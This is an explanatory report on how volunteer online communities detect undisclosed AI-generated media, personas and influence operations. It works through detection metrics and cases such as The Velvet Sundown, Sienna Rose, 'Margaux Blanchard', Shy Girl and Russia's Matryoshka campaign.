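# How well volunteer online communities detect undisclosed AI-generated media and personas

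## What counts as a community detecting undisclosed AI?

Generative models are computer programs that produce text, images, audio or video on request. *Undisclosed AI media* means any such work that someone presents without saying that a model made all or most of it. An *AI persona* is an invented person, such as a musician, a journalist or an ordinary forum user, whose words, face or voice come from a model.

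Most large platforms ask people who upload realistic AI media to label it, but many uploaders don't. *The Human Guide to Detecting AI Imagery*, a manual that the European non-profit AI Forensics published in March 2026, puts the unlabelled share of AI content on platforms such as TikTok at half or more. So spotting unlabelled content is often left to fans, readers, forum moderators, volunteer encyclopedia editors and hobby investigators. These groups differ in what they can see and do, and people use "detected" for anything from one sceptical comment to a deleted account.

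### Who does the noticing

The loosest kind of community is an audience, whose members came for the song or the story and happened to notice something odd. Such suspicion is older than generative AI, as NPR's *From ghostwriters to false identities* (2026) recounts for pop music, and it falls on real artists as well as invented ones. An audience is large and sometimes knows a genre deeply, but it has no procedure for checking suspicions, nobody responsible for doing so, and no record of the suspicions that came to nothing.

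A few forums exist only to judge whether media is real. One is the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, which Elmas (2026) studied in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*. People come to such a forum expecting fakes, which makes them more attentive but may also lead them to see fakes that aren't there.

Volunteers who maintain a site can also remove content. Each of Reddit's forums, called subreddits, has volunteer moderators who write and enforce local rules. For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) interviewed fifteen moderators of subreddits that restrict AI content. Moderators have tools that ordinary members lack, but they still rely on those members. One from r/news called users "the first line of defense". On Wikipedia, a few editors noticed a spread of unnatural writing, and a group formed WikiProject AI Cleanup to deal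 with it, according to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*.

Volunteer investigators look at networks of accounts more than at single items. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes Antibot4Navalny as an anonymous group of disinformation researchers who work to unmask Russian bots. The Insider's *Researchers uncover an American botnet supporting the Trump administration* reports that the group also studied more than 1,360 fake accounts on X that promoted the administration. A person can run a fake account by hand, so exposing a network does not by itself show that AI wrote its posts.

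When a newsroom exposes undisclosed AI through its own checks, this counts as community detection only if a volunteer's tip prompted it. Journalists are paid, so they are not volunteers, but they often turn suspicion into proof. They can call an employer or ask a supposed expert for identification. In *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, Waugh (2026) describes how the trade title Press Gazette investigated a "Dr Eleni Nicolaou". It found no sign of her practice online. Her profiles all led back to the website of a company that sells paint-by-numbers kits, and she did not answer requests to verify her identity. Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with sources, removed her. The case also reflects badly on the profession, because other journalists had featured her more than 30 times in a matter of months before Press Gazette checked.

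### Suspicion, agreement, proof and action

People use "detection" to mean suspicion, group agreement, confirmation or action by a platform, and success at one does not guarantee the next. For example, a listener might comment that a song's singer sounds synthetic, which is a suspicion. Two hundred others might come to agree, though the singer could still be real. Evidence, such as the uploader admitting to using a music generator, would confirm the suspicion. The platform, here a streaming service, acts if it labels the song or takes it down.

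A study can deliberately count suspicions without checking whether they are correct. In *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits*, Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2024) searched posts up to the end of 2023 in 57 art forums on Reddit. They counted images that the poster said were made with AI or that commenters suspected were, which together made up less than 0.5% of image posts. They did not try to establish whether the suspected images were AI-generated, so the figure can't be read as the share of AI images in those forums or the share that members caught. It measures only how often posters disclosed AI use or commenters suspected it.

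Agreement among commenters is weaker evidence than it seems, because later commenters have usually read the earlier comments. Two hundred votes may include only four or five independent judgments, with the rest influenced by what others had already said.

Undisclosed AI use often can't be proved. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *AI Detection Reporting Guide* describes a shift in the goal of detection, from definitive identification to assessing probability. Moderators face the same uncertainty. One told Lloyd and colleagues that the team might watch an account for a while before banning it, for fear of punishing someone who had not used a chatbot.

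A community can remove AI-generated media without first proving that it is AI-generated. The moderators of r/interestingasfuck, a forum with 13 million members, took down an AI video of a parrot after it had gained thousands of upvotes. They cited a rule that posts must be interesting, according to 404 Media's *Reddit's 'Interesting as Fuck' Community Rules That AI-Generated Video Is Not Interesting*. Wikipedia has tried to shorten the delay before removal. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* describes a policy that lets an administrator quickly delete AI-generated articles that meet set criteria. Any claim about how fast a community works depends on whether it measures the time to the first doubtful comment, which may come within minutes of a post, or to the removal, which may come days later or never.

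### What people go on

A *perceptual cue* is a sign of AI generation in the item itself. For example, a photograph of a village fair might show a woman with six fingers on one hand. Anyone can spot this in seconds without leaving the page, but such cues date quickly. GIJN no longer counts malformed hands as reliable evidence, and garbled lettering is mostly no longer reliable either. AI Forensics still lists both as things to check, but cautions that visual artefacts are not definitive proof and that viewers should look for more than one sign.

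*Source tracing* is a search for where an item first appeared. For example, a forum member might see a picture of a flooded high street shared as last night's news, run a reverse image search, which uses the picture itself as the query, and find the same picture in an AI artist's online gallery, dated two months earlier. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) describes a version of this routine for researchers classifying doubtful posts. They first check the title, description, hashtags and account name for any hint of AI, then take a screenshot of a suspicious frame and search for it. In one of the paper's worked examples, the search identified a deepfake from 2022. Tracing can also clear an item, as in another example where the search led the researchers to conclude that generative AI had not made it.

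A *footprint check* is a search for traces of a supposed person outside the account. For example, a check on a folk singer with three albums and a large following might find no concerts, no other musicians who remember the singer, and no photographs from before last spring. Waugh's inquiry into the art therapist was a footprint check. Its weakness is that it treats missing traces as evidence, when shy people, beginners and people who work under pseudonyms also leave few traces.

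A *coordination cue* is a sign that someone runs many accounts together. For example, twelve accounts that claim to belong to strangers in different towns might all complain about the same bus company within one minute, with the same spelling mistake. Real operations can be nearly as crude. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for the network-analysis firm Graphika, describes a pro-China campaign that flooded platforms with identical videos and a Russia-linked one whose many websites ran almost identical headlines.

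Perceptual cues provide evidence about how someone made an item, footprint checks about whether a person exists, and coordination cues about who controls the accounts. Twelve identical complaints are good evidence that one person or group is behind them, but poor evidence that a language model wrote them, because someone could have copied and pasted the text. Source tracing can help answer almost any of these questions, depending on what the source contains.

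Three technical aids promise to do some of this work without the crowd.

An *automated detector* is software that estimates from an item's content whether a model generated it. Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia contributors, runs their edits through a detector named Pangram and treats a flag as a reason to look again, never as definitive proof (Wiki Education, *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, 2026).

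A *watermark* is a machine-readable signal that a generator embeds in content when creating it. Google's SynthID is an invisible watermark, and *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) notes that Google controls access to the service that checks for it.

A *provenance record* is signed data, attached to a file, about how the file was made and edited. In the main standard, C2PA (named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), these records are called Content Credentials.

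### Scoring a judgement

Scoring any of these methods requires *ground truth*, meaning independent knowledge of whether each item is AI-generated. Suppose a forum votes on each of 100 pictures, of which 20 are AI-generated and 80 are real.

| | Forum says AI | Forum says real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pictures | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Real pictures | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

Suppose a forum judges 100 items, 20 of which are AI-generated. It calls 28 items AI and is right about 16 of them. *Recall* is the share of AI items that the forum identifies, here 16 of 20, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of items called AI that are AI, here 16 of 28, or 57%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of real items that the forum calls AI, here 12 of 80, or 15%. The *base rate* is the share of AI items among all items judged, here 20%.

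Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 84%. This is only slightly better than the 80% a forum would score if it called every picture real and therefore detected no AI-generated ones.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The forum's precision depends on what share of the pictures are AI-generated, even if its skill stays the same. With its recall and false-positive rate unchanged, precision rises to 84% if half the pictures are AI-generated. If only 2 in 100 are, precision falls to about 10%, meaning that about nine in ten accusations are against real pictures.

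Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* tells editors not to put too much trust in their own impressions, and cites research in which heavy users of language models judged articles correctly about 90% of the time. The share of such a person's accusations that are correct, called precision, also depends on how many of the articles are AI-generated. If the person is right 90% of the time on AI and human articles alike, precision is 90% only when half the articles are AI-generated. If 5% are, 1,000 articles yield 45 correct accusations and 95 false ones, and precision is about 32%.

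Publication dates can provide part of the ground truth. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) set two detectors to flag 1% of articles written before the release of GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. At that setting, they flagged more than 5% of newly created English articles. If new human writing resembles older human writing, false alarms account for at most about one in five of those flags. The method doesn't measure recall, because nobody knows how many AI articles went unflagged.

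### Why a list of exposures gives no detection rate

News stories cover only the fakes that someone noticed, which can lead readers to think that all fakes are noticeable. Some writers call this mistake the *Toupée fallacy*, after the person who is sure that all toupees look fake because they take the convincing ones for natural hair. People likewise take convincing AI personas for real people.

The number of fakes a community exposes doesn't show what share of them it catches, known as its recall. Suppose fans exposed 40 invented musicians in a year. Their recall was 80% if there were 50 in all, but 1% if there were 4,000. A moderator of r/news told Lloyd and colleagues that the team removes the obvious items, "but there has to be a lot that we're missing."

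The list is probably biased as well as short. Clumsy fakes are easier to catch, more people see popular ones, and a maker's confession makes a case more likely to be reported. Exposures also can't be used to measure precision, because a false accusation that is dropped in a comment thread leaves about as little trace as a fake that succeeds. A rise in exposures from one year to the next could mean that communities got better at detection or only that there were more fakes. A good case can show that a method worked once, how it worked and how long it took.

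Two research designs avoid the problem. One gives people items whose answers the researcher or the submitter already knows, as Elmas did with challenge posts on r/RealOrAI, and scores their verdicts. This yields recall, precision and the false-positive rate together. However, people who know they are playing a guessing game look harder than people who are scrolling. The mix of AI and real items is also specific to the game, so the precision will not carry over to an ordinary feed even if the recall and false-positive rate do.

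In the other design, researchers plant AI accounts among people who do not expect them and count how many are noticed. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reconstructs one such case, in which University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView for four months. This design comes closest to measuring recall in ordinary life, but it requires deceiving people who never agreed to take part. It also gives no false-positive rate unless someone counts the accusations made against genuine members over the same period.

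## How were invented musicians, journalists and authors exposed?

Four recent exposures, of a rock band, a soul singer, a freelance journalist and a horror novel, are documented well enough to date most of their steps. Only the band's makers confessed. Nobody has credibly come forward for the singer or the journalist, and the novelist denies the charge. Because all four became news, we can't tell from them how many similar cases went unnoticed. In these four cases, what first made someone suspicious was rarely what later convinced other people.

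### The Velvet Sundown, June and July 2025

The Velvet Sundown appeared on Spotify on 5 June 2025 with an album of mild 1970s-style rock and released a second album on 20 June. The band's profile named four members, including a "vocalist and mellotron sorcerer" called Gabe Farrow (The Fader, *The Velvet Sundown's AI saga is 2025's weirdest music story*, 2025).

Many early listeners came across Velvet Sundown on Spotify playlists without looking for the band. Some heard it on Discover Weekly, which software assembles for each user, and others on playlists compiled by other users. In *An AI Band Went Viral. So What?*, the music writer Dalla Riva found the band's tracks scattered through a user's playlist called "Vietnam War Music", among songs by Creedence Clearwater Revival and the Rolling Stones. Someone who shuffles that playlist will probably take an unfamiliar song for an obscure one from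 the period. Dalla Riva suspected that the people behind the band also ran the user-compiled playlists, since only a few accounts seemed to own them, but had no proof.

On 25 June a Reddit user called the band "100% AI-generated". The date comes from a company blog post, VIVE's *Meet Velvet Sundown, the Viral AI Band on Spotify* (2025), which is not an ideal source, but it fits the events that followed. Someone on X made the same accusation on 26 June, and the trade publication Music Ally ran an article that day. By then the band had passed 300,000 monthly listeners, Spotify's count of the people who played an artist in the past four weeks.

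*Seemingly AI band racks up over 400,000 monthly listeners* (McLaughlin, 2025) describes Redditors who came across the band in Discover Weekly, checked its online footprint and found almost nothing outside the streaming profiles. Dalla Riva read a Reddit post, looked into it and put the findings in a TikTok video that drew 20,000 views. A Music Ally writer saw the video and mentioned it. If VIVE's date is right, the Reddit post reached the trade press in about a day.

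Reporters then repeated the check and found more. *An "Indie Rock Band" That Appears to Be Entirely AI-Generated* (Al-Sibai, 2025) reports that neither Music Ally nor Futurism could find any trace of the four members from before June 2025, apart from a defunct Instagram account for a cat called Milo Rains. The band's biography had also included a sentence of praise attributed to Billboard, which the magazine seems never to have published. After the first press reports, someone removed Billboard's name but kept the sentence. The made-up quotation is better evidence than the missing traces, because somebody had to invent it, but it only proves dishonest promotion, which a human band could also engage in.

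The best-known evidence, a set of glossy band photographs on Instagram, appeared after the Reddit post. Stereogum's *AI-Generated Psych-Rock Band The Velvet Sundown Rack Up Hundreds Of Thousands* (2025), published on 28 June, dates the band's Instagram account to 27 June. The Fader dates the account to the start of July and says it started the whole conversation, but the Reddit post came two days before the account existed. Listeners may have been suspicious of the cover art and pictures on the streaming profile. The Instagram photographs mostly convinced people who heard about the band later.

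#### Did Deezer's label come first?

Deezer, a French streaming service, labels albums on which its automated detector finds fully AI-generated tracks. Deezer (2025) announced the labels on 20 June, the day the band released its second album and five days before the Reddit post. The date of the announcement doesn't establish when Deezer first labelled this band's albums.

The earliest dated sightings of Deezer's AI label on The Velvet Sundown's page are from 28 June. Stereogum mentioned the label that day, as did a user on Deezer's forum who was replying to *Deezer Just Rolled Out the World's First AI Music Tagging System*, an announcement by the community manager Jaime.Deezer (2025). The user could see the label in the web player but not in the German desktop app, and had heard the band through Spotify's Discover Weekly the week before. Deezer confirmed the label to reporters on 30 June,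 according to TechRadar's *Spotify's latest breakout band The Velvet Sundown appears to be AI-generated*.

Deezer's label may have been in place before the Reddit post, but the first record of anyone seeing it dates from three days after the post. Accounts of how the Redditors became suspicious mention Discover Weekly and the missing background, not Deezer. Listeners and Deezer's software most likely flagged the music independently, especially since Spotify users had little reason to check a rival service.

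The label mattered more to the press. PC Gamer's *Accused of being AI* (2025) called the photographs, biography and rapid releases circumstantial, but described Deezer's notice as "the final nail in the coffin". In the notice, Deezer said only that some tracks "may have been created using artificial intelligence".

#### The false spokesman

The people behind the band stayed quiet for several days, and a man with no connection to them posed as the band. Webworm's *Rolling Stone Gets Hoaxed About a Hoax* reprints his account. On 29 June the man, who had a background in platform safety, renamed an old X account @Velvet_Sundown. He had ChatGPT write an angry thread insisting that the band was human, then tagged journalists who had covered the story and complained that they had never asked for comment. Several outlets added the denial to their articles and attributed it to the band.

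Reporters soon asked him for interviews. He found that he could ask for their deadlines and send his answers about an hour before, which left them little time to check anything. On 2 July, under the name Andrew Frelon, he spoke by telephone to a Washington Post reporter, who pressed him on his connection to the band, and to a Rolling Stone reporter, who pressed him on the band's use of AI. Rolling Stone published his "admission" that the band used Suno, a music generator. A day later he confessed that he had nothing to do with the band. CBC News has since identified him as Tim Boucher (Tobitt, 2025, *AI hoaxer, a fake X account and the case of Margaux Blanchard*).

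Bullshit Hunting's *A Free OSINT Lesson* names two checks that would have caught Frelon. One was to look at the band's Spotify profile, which linked to a different X account. The other was to look at when his account was created, which was March, while everything else about the band dated from June. The earliest reporters could not have used the Spotify link, since by Frelon's own estimate it went up around 30 June. The creation date was available from the start, and Stereogum did look at it, but reasoned that an account created before the controversy probably did belong to the band.

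Even Dalla Riva, who had helped to expose the band, reported the Rolling Stone interview as a confession. Frelon's claim about AI happened to be right, but he was guessing without inside knowledge, so the interview was not independent confirmation.

The real confirmation came from the band's official accounts, which described it as "a synthetic music project guided by human creative direction". The Fader dates that statement to 5 July, while Berklee's *The Velvet Sundown* (2025) gives 3 July. It came about a month after the first album and eight to ten days after the Reddit post. The makers still did not give their names.

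#### An audience that kept growing

Exposure did the band no obvious harm. It had over 400,000 monthly listeners on 28 June, about 750,000 when Frelon confessed, and over 1.4 million by the time Berklee wrote about it later that summer. Much of the growth probably came from curiosity, and some may have come from bots, since anyone can buy fake streams.

Many people heard the songs without noticing anything wrong. The Daily Dot's *AI-generated band “The Velvet Sundown” hits 500K Spotify listens in one month* quotes a listener who had played the first album the week before and thought it "sounded OK". Another, a lifelong classic rock listener, found the band on a Vietnam War playlist and was about to ask a friend about it when the articles appeared. A large audience can catch a fake even if nearly everyone in it is fooled, because it may take only one person to notice and post about it.

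Listeners can only expose songs they hear. Deezer reported in June 2025 that it was receiving more than 20,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day and that most were never played.

### Sienna Rose, January 2026

Half a year later, listeners applied much the same checks to a soul singer, Sienna Rose, with less certain results. In January 2026 three Rose songs were in Spotify's Viral Top 50, and one had passed five million plays. The BBC's *The mysterious singer with millions of streams* (2026) counted at least 45 tracks uploaded by Rose between 28 September and 5 December, an average of about two every three days, and found no concerts. An Instagram account for Rose, by then deactivated, had shown a series of similar headshots in soft, unreal light.

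It's hard to say who noticed first, because the BBC quotes listeners without dating their posts. Two of them first became suspicious because of the music. A TikTok music critic liked a song but felt that something about it was "uncanny valley", so checked the singer's profile and decided that it was AI. Someone on X had been listening to Olivia Dean when Spotify recommended Rose as a similar artist, and reached the same view after "a few songs".

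Others picked out a hiss in tracks such as "Under the Rain". The BBC explains that generators such as Suno and Udio start from white noise and refine it until it resembles music, and says this quirk lets Deezer flag AI songs. But the Deezer scientist it quotes, Gabriel Meseguer-Brocal, describes errors that people cannot hear and that show up only after "a few mathematical operations". The hiss may have the same cause as the errors Deezer detects, but it is different evidence. A hiss can also come from a cheap microphone or from a producer who wants an old-fashioned sound.

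Interest in Rose grew after the pop star Selena Gomez used one of her songs in an Instagram post about the Golden Globes. The song later disappeared from the post as questions about the singer spread. By then Rose had about 3.6 million monthly listeners, according to TechRadar's *We think it’s vitally important to be transparent with listeners*. That was more than ten times the Velvet Sundown's audience when Reddit users first raised suspicions about the band.

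Deezer told TechRadar that its tool had tagged "the majority" of Sienna Rose's albums as AI-generated. TechRadar treated this as proof that the singer was an "AI fake", but analysing recordings can't show whether she exists. Some listeners thought she was a real person who used AI to make her music, which Deezer's statement doesn't rule out. The BBC also allowed that she might be a real singer who avoids attention or is recording under a pseudonym because of a contract dispute. One record label listed Rose on its website as "London-based". Neither that label nor the one credited on several songs had settled the question when the BBC published.

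#### "I feel real"

New Instagram and TikTok accounts for Sienna Rose then appeared. iMusician's *Sienna Rose and the Growing Conversation Around AI Artists* describes videos of her singing along to her songs, supposed childhood photographs, and talk of a tour in 2026. In one video she answered people who said she didn't exist by saying, "I feel real." That video later disappeared from Instagram, but other accounts had already copied it.

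Viewers again relied on perceptual cues, such as a painting on the wall that changed during one clip and nonsensical lettering on a jersey dress in another. TechRadar found the singer appearing on a podcast that had no name and whose host's eyes wandered. It also noted that the TikTok account had only 3,867 followers, although the singer had millions of listeners. But a new or unofficial account could easily have that few, and the Frelon affair gives reason to ask who ran it. TechRadar referred only to accounts "claiming to be her", and nobody had shown that the people behind the videos were also behind the music.

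Several TikTok users also tried source tracing. They said they had found a real woman whose videos someone had taken and overlaid with Rose's face and body. iMusician reports this claim as unverified. If true, it would be far better evidence than a moving painting, because anyone could compare the two videos.

The case shows a weakness in the footprint check. Sceptics had pointed to the lack of social media accounts, and within weeks accounts appeared. Someone who can generate clips and childhood photographs can easily post them. Inventing a concert that strangers remember attending is harder, so the lack of concerts remains the better clue.

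### "Margaux Blanchard", April to August 2025

In this case, the fake was exposed mainly by editors rather than an online community. The case is still a useful comparison because it shows what happens when people who notice a fake don't tell each other.

In April 2025, Business Insider published two personal essays under the byline Margaux Blanchard, two days apart, one about working from home as a parent and the other about having a first child at 45. At least four more outlets published Blanchard that spring and summer, and in May the technology magazine Wired ran a Blanchard feature about couples who marry inside online games. Mashable and Fast Company followed up the Wired story. *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles* (Tobitt, 2025), the Press Gazette investigation that made the affair public, is the source for these details.

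#### What happened at Wired

Wired became suspicious in the days after publication, when the writer could not supply enough information for its payments system and insisted on PayPal or a cheque, according to a Wired statement quoted in Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*. An editor then ran the article through two AI-detection tools, and both judged it likely to be human work. Wired looked more closely at the details and at the writer's emails, and concluded that the story was "an AI fabrication". It admitted that the article had not had a proper fact-check or a final edit by a senior editor.

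Tobitt reported in August that Wired removed the article two weeks after publication, but in September that it did so within days. Wired said the payment trouble arose "in the days after publication", so it probably became suspicious within days and removed the article after about two weeks. Tobitt may have conflated the two events in the September report.

Both detectors may have missed machine-written text, or a person may have written or heavily reworked a story whose interviewees were invented. Nobody has established which. The people in the article could not be found, which was enough reason to withdraw it whether or not AI had written the text.

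When Wired took the feature down, it explained only that the article did not meet its editorial standards, so other editors could not have learned from the note that someone was selling invented stories. Blanchard's articles stayed up elsewhere and the pitches continued, including one to City AM Magazine in July about silent dance parties that double as fitness classes.

#### The town that did not exist

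At the start of August, Blanchard pitched a story to Jacob Furedi, who edits Dispatch, a small publication devoted to long reported features. The story was about "Gravemont", a former mining town in Colorado that had supposedly become a secret training ground for death investigators. Furedi thought the pitch sounded like ChatGPT, though it was otherwise perfect for Dispatch. He searched for the town and found nothing.

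Blanchard said that the town did not advertise itself and that the evidence came from public records requests and conversations with former trainees. Furedi asked to see the requests. Blanchard ignored the question and offered five to seven days of reporting on the ground for $670. On 15 August Furedi accused Blanchard of publishing fabricated stories and got no response.

Furedi also alerted Press Gazette, which checked each name in the published work. It found no trace of a Chicago wedding officiant named in the Wired piece or of a Toronto streetwear label's co-founder named in another article. Some names loosely matched real people. A Disneyland "content creator" said to have over 100,000 followers shared a name with a woman who had 230 followers and had once posted about taking her children to Disneyland.

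Outlets removed the work quickly once another journalist asked about it. Business Insider deleted both of Blanchard's essays two and a half hours after Press Gazette raised its doubts on 19 August. By early September, all six outlets that Press Gazette had identified had taken Blanchard's work down. Business Insider later removed 38 more essays published under other names. A Washington Post inquiry, quoted in Slashdot's *Wired Retracts Article By 'AI Freelancer'*, linked one of those bylines to Blanchard.

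#### The editors who had said no

After the story broke, it emerged that several editors had already seen through Blanchard. One had asked for earlier work and received two scholarly papers with Blanchard's name pasted over the real authors' names. Another, at a magazine that publishes long reported features, had rejected a vague pitch and invented an example to show what was missing, and Blanchard had replied with a promise to interview the invented example.

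Each of these editors had a good reason to refuse, but each refusal protected only one publication. The first editor admitted that the trick might have worked if Blanchard had already had bylines at well-known outlets. By August Blanchard had several, and the pitch to Furedi linked to one. Each editor who was fooled made Blanchard more convincing to the next, and the editors who weren't fooled had not warned others publicly. Editors who had turned Blanchard down also had more reason to come forward than those who had nearly said yes.

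The person behind Blanchard remains unknown. An X account in Blanchard's name appeared after the exposure, and its user claimed to be Andrew Frelon, the Velvet Sundown impostor. A post on Frelon's Medium page described an automated system that invented and pitched stories, but it was tagged "satire" and "fiction". Tobitt advises a high degree of scepticism.

Another editor, Steve Dinneen of City AM Magazine, did reach the person behind a false byline. He had received about 300 replies to a public request for ideas, and by the time he read one from "Joseph Wales", supposedly an American writer, he was too tired to notice anything wrong. He began to have doubts around the third email. He eventually traced the writer to Nairobi and interviewed him by video call, and the man said he had used an AI model to write his pitches. Dinneen told Tobitt that such pitches would have been very easy to spot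 six months earlier.

### *Shy Girl*, February 2025 to March 2026

Mia Ballard, author of the horror novel *Shy Girl*, is a real person, so readers had no invented life to investigate and had only the prose as evidence.

Ballard self-published the novel in February 2025. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the book, about a young woman whose captor makes her live as his pet, drew good early reviews and thousands of ratings on the book site Goodreads. The publisher Hachette released it in Britain that autumn and planned an American edition for spring 2026. Pajiba's *Publisher Hachette Cancels Horror Novel Shy Girl Over Suspected AI Use* reports that the book sold about 1,800 copies in Britain.

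Accounts disagree on when the accusations began. Writeo (2026), a software vendor's blog, traces them to a Reddit post of January 2026. Publishers Weekly says that readers had been "raising alarms" for months before the cancellation in March. It also quotes the industry consultant Thad McIllroy, who found it hard to believe that nobody at Hachette knew of the online discussions, since such chatter is a publisher's main reason to buy a self-published book. His argument makes most sense if the debate began before Hachette acquired the book, which would put the first doubts in 2025. January may only be when one post attracted wide attention.

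Readers based their case on style, finding the prose shallow and repetitive. According to the anonymous news site Latest News, one long YouTube analysis counted "edge" 84 times and "sharp" 159 times, often in places where the words made little sense. These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how often other horror novels of the same length use those words. Weak prose may also be poor evidence of AI. Lou Covey, a magazine editor who commented on the Blanchard affair, said that AI-written articles were "completely indistinguishable from content produced by mediocre writing".

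In January, Max Spero, the chief executive of the AI-detection company Pangram, ran the novel through its detector. Latest News describes this as Spero's own test, while Writeo reports that Hachette brought the company in. Even a firm positive result would leave open the main question of who put AI-generated text in the novel, because a detector examines only the words.

Ballard told the New York Times that the writing was her own and that someone else had used AI while editing the book, without her knowledge. Publishers Weekly describes this person as a friend, while For Reading Addicts' *Publisher pulls horror novel amid AI claims* (2026) describes them as an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version. By her account, then, AI was used on the text, although she denies using it herself. How much of the novel it produced is unresolved.

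Hachette cancelled the American edition on 19 March 2026, a day after the Times presented its evidence to the publisher, and also withdrew the British edition. In a statement, Hachette spoke of protecting original creative expression and said it asks authors to disclose any use of AI. The statement explains Hachette's business decision but does not establish who wrote which parts of the book. McIllroy complained that Hachette had given Ballard no chance to defend herself. Ballard said she was pursuing legal action.

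Some coverage presented the accusation as fact, though the public record supports only an allegation. Somers (2026) did so in the headline *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated*, and Counter Craft's *What It Means that Hachette Just Canceled an AI Novel* states that the author used a language model to write the book. Wall (2026), in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*, used "allegedly".

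The accusation also reached far more people than the British edition did. Writeo puts the YouTube video at more than 1.2 million views, several hundred for every copy that Hachette sold in Britain. Most people who have heard of *Shy Girl* probably know it as an AI-written novel, whether or not it is one.

### Which cues worked, and how long they took

Suspicion usually started with something easy to notice, such as a song that sounded bland or a pitch that read like ChatGPT. At Wired, however, a payment form raised suspicions that the editing process had not. Perceptual cues prompted people to look further, but they did not settle any of the four cases.

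Footprint checks did more to persuade people, and they worked best when the story made a claim that someone could test. Four musicians with no past are suspicious, but anyone can check whether a town in Colorado exists. Such checks could not help with *Shy Girl*, which helps explain why the argument over it ran for months and is still unresolved.

The cases also differed in which step took longest. Listeners took 20 days to raise the alarm about the Velvet Sundown, and confirmation came little more than a week later. Wired had doubts within days, but the public did not learn of them for another three months. Readers of *Shy Girl* voiced their suspicions publicly, but the publisher took at least seven weeks, and perhaps much longer, to respond. In both publishing cases, a journalist's direct question got a faster response than the earlier doubts had.

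| Case | What raised suspicion | What settled it, or came closest | First release to public suspicion | Public suspicion to outcome | Known audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Velvet Sundown | No trace of the members | The makers' admission | 20 days | 8 to 10 days | Over 300,000 monthly listeners at first suspicion; roughly 750,000 to 1 million at the admission |
| Sienna Rose | Generic sound and a hiss, then no concerts | Deezer's flags on most albums; the singer's existence is unconfirmed | Under four months from the first counted uploads; exact date unknown | No final outcome | About 3.6 million monthly listeners in January 2026 |
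| Margaux Blanchard | A payment request at Wired; a pitch that sounded like ChatGPT at Dispatch | A town that does not exist and sources nobody could find; AI authorship is inferred | About four months; Wired had private doubts within days of publishing | All six outlets had removed the work within two weeks | Unknown |
| *Shy Girl* | Repetitive, shallow prose | Nothing has settled authorship; the publisher cancelled after a newspaper's inquiry | Disputed; 11 months at most | At least seven weeks | About 1,800 copies of the British edition |

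## How do volunteers uncover influence operations that use AI?

An influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway public opinion or a political outcome by people who hide who they are or what they want, which is roughly how OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines it. That definition doesn't mention AI, and paid staff in troll farms ran such operations without it.

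A single fake post rarely reveals an operation. A broadcaster can quickly confirm that a clip with its logo is fake, but not whether a prankster, a fraudster or a government contractor made it. People who hunt for operations therefore spend most of their time looking for signs of coordination, such as shared timing and reused material. They often establish whether an AI model made a particular clip only at the end.

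### How Antibot4Navalny found Matryoshka

The best-documented volunteer investigation is Antibot4Navalny's work on a Russian operation called Matryoshka. The New Arab calls the collective a volunteer group, although one of its leaders works on it full time. In a 2024 interview with The Record, titled *Antibot4Navalny*, that leader said the group had a handful of regular contributors and dozens of followers who helped when asked.

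The group looks for networks of fake accounts rather than debunking false stories one by one, because refuting a story takes far more work than inventing one. Its members start with a few accounts that seem fake in a similar way, work out what they have in common, and publish once they have enough evidence. They then record which new accounts join the network and what those accounts promote. The shared feature can be very crude. In Doppelgänger, a Russian network that copies the websites of Western newspapers, the accounts associated with the United States had names beginning with D, the French ones with J and the German ones with R.

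The collective Antibot4Navalny and the news agency AFP published their findings on the influence operation Matryoshka in January 2024, according to the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2024). Antibot4Navalny named the operation after the Russian nesting doll. Other researchers call it Operation Overload or Storm-1679.

Matryoshka's operators asked journalists to check the fakes they had made themselves. *Matriochka* (2024), a technical report by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, describes the routine. Two or three accounts post a fake on X within minutes of one another. About 30 to 45 minutes later, two or three other accounts begin sharing it in replies to newsrooms and fact-checkers, asking them to verify it. The replies go out about 45 seconds apart for several hours and reach 50 to 150 targets. The accounts usually swap roles in the next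 round. VIGINUM counted at least 90 rounds and more than 500 targeted X accounts by June 2024.

Each reply looks harmless, because strangers often ask AFP whether a video is real. The pattern appears only when someone compares the replies. Within each country, for example, the accounts approached their targets in the same order, so VIGINUM inferred that the operators were working through a list. It also concluded that people probably ran the accounts by hand, because the accounts made mistakes that software probably wouldn't. One account posted text meant for another, and someone contacted a user called "lobs", probably mistaking it for the French magazine *Le Nouvel Obs*.

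VIGINUM dates the first known round to 5 September 2023, and the Finnish software company CheckFirst puts the start in August, so public exposure took four or five months. It is hard to say whether that is fast. Matryoshka wrote to hundreds of fact-checkers and also targeted Antibot4Navalny's account, which made it much easier to find than an operation that avoids such contact. The case is therefore weak evidence of how well volunteers would detect an operation that never contacts likely investigators.

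### Cloned professors and generated riots

The operation the volunteers exposed in January 2024 made little visible use of generative AI. VIGINUM describes news reports apparently assembled from stock footage and royalty-free music, doctored screenshots, and photographs of real streets with graffiti edited in. The accounts did have computer-generated profile pictures.

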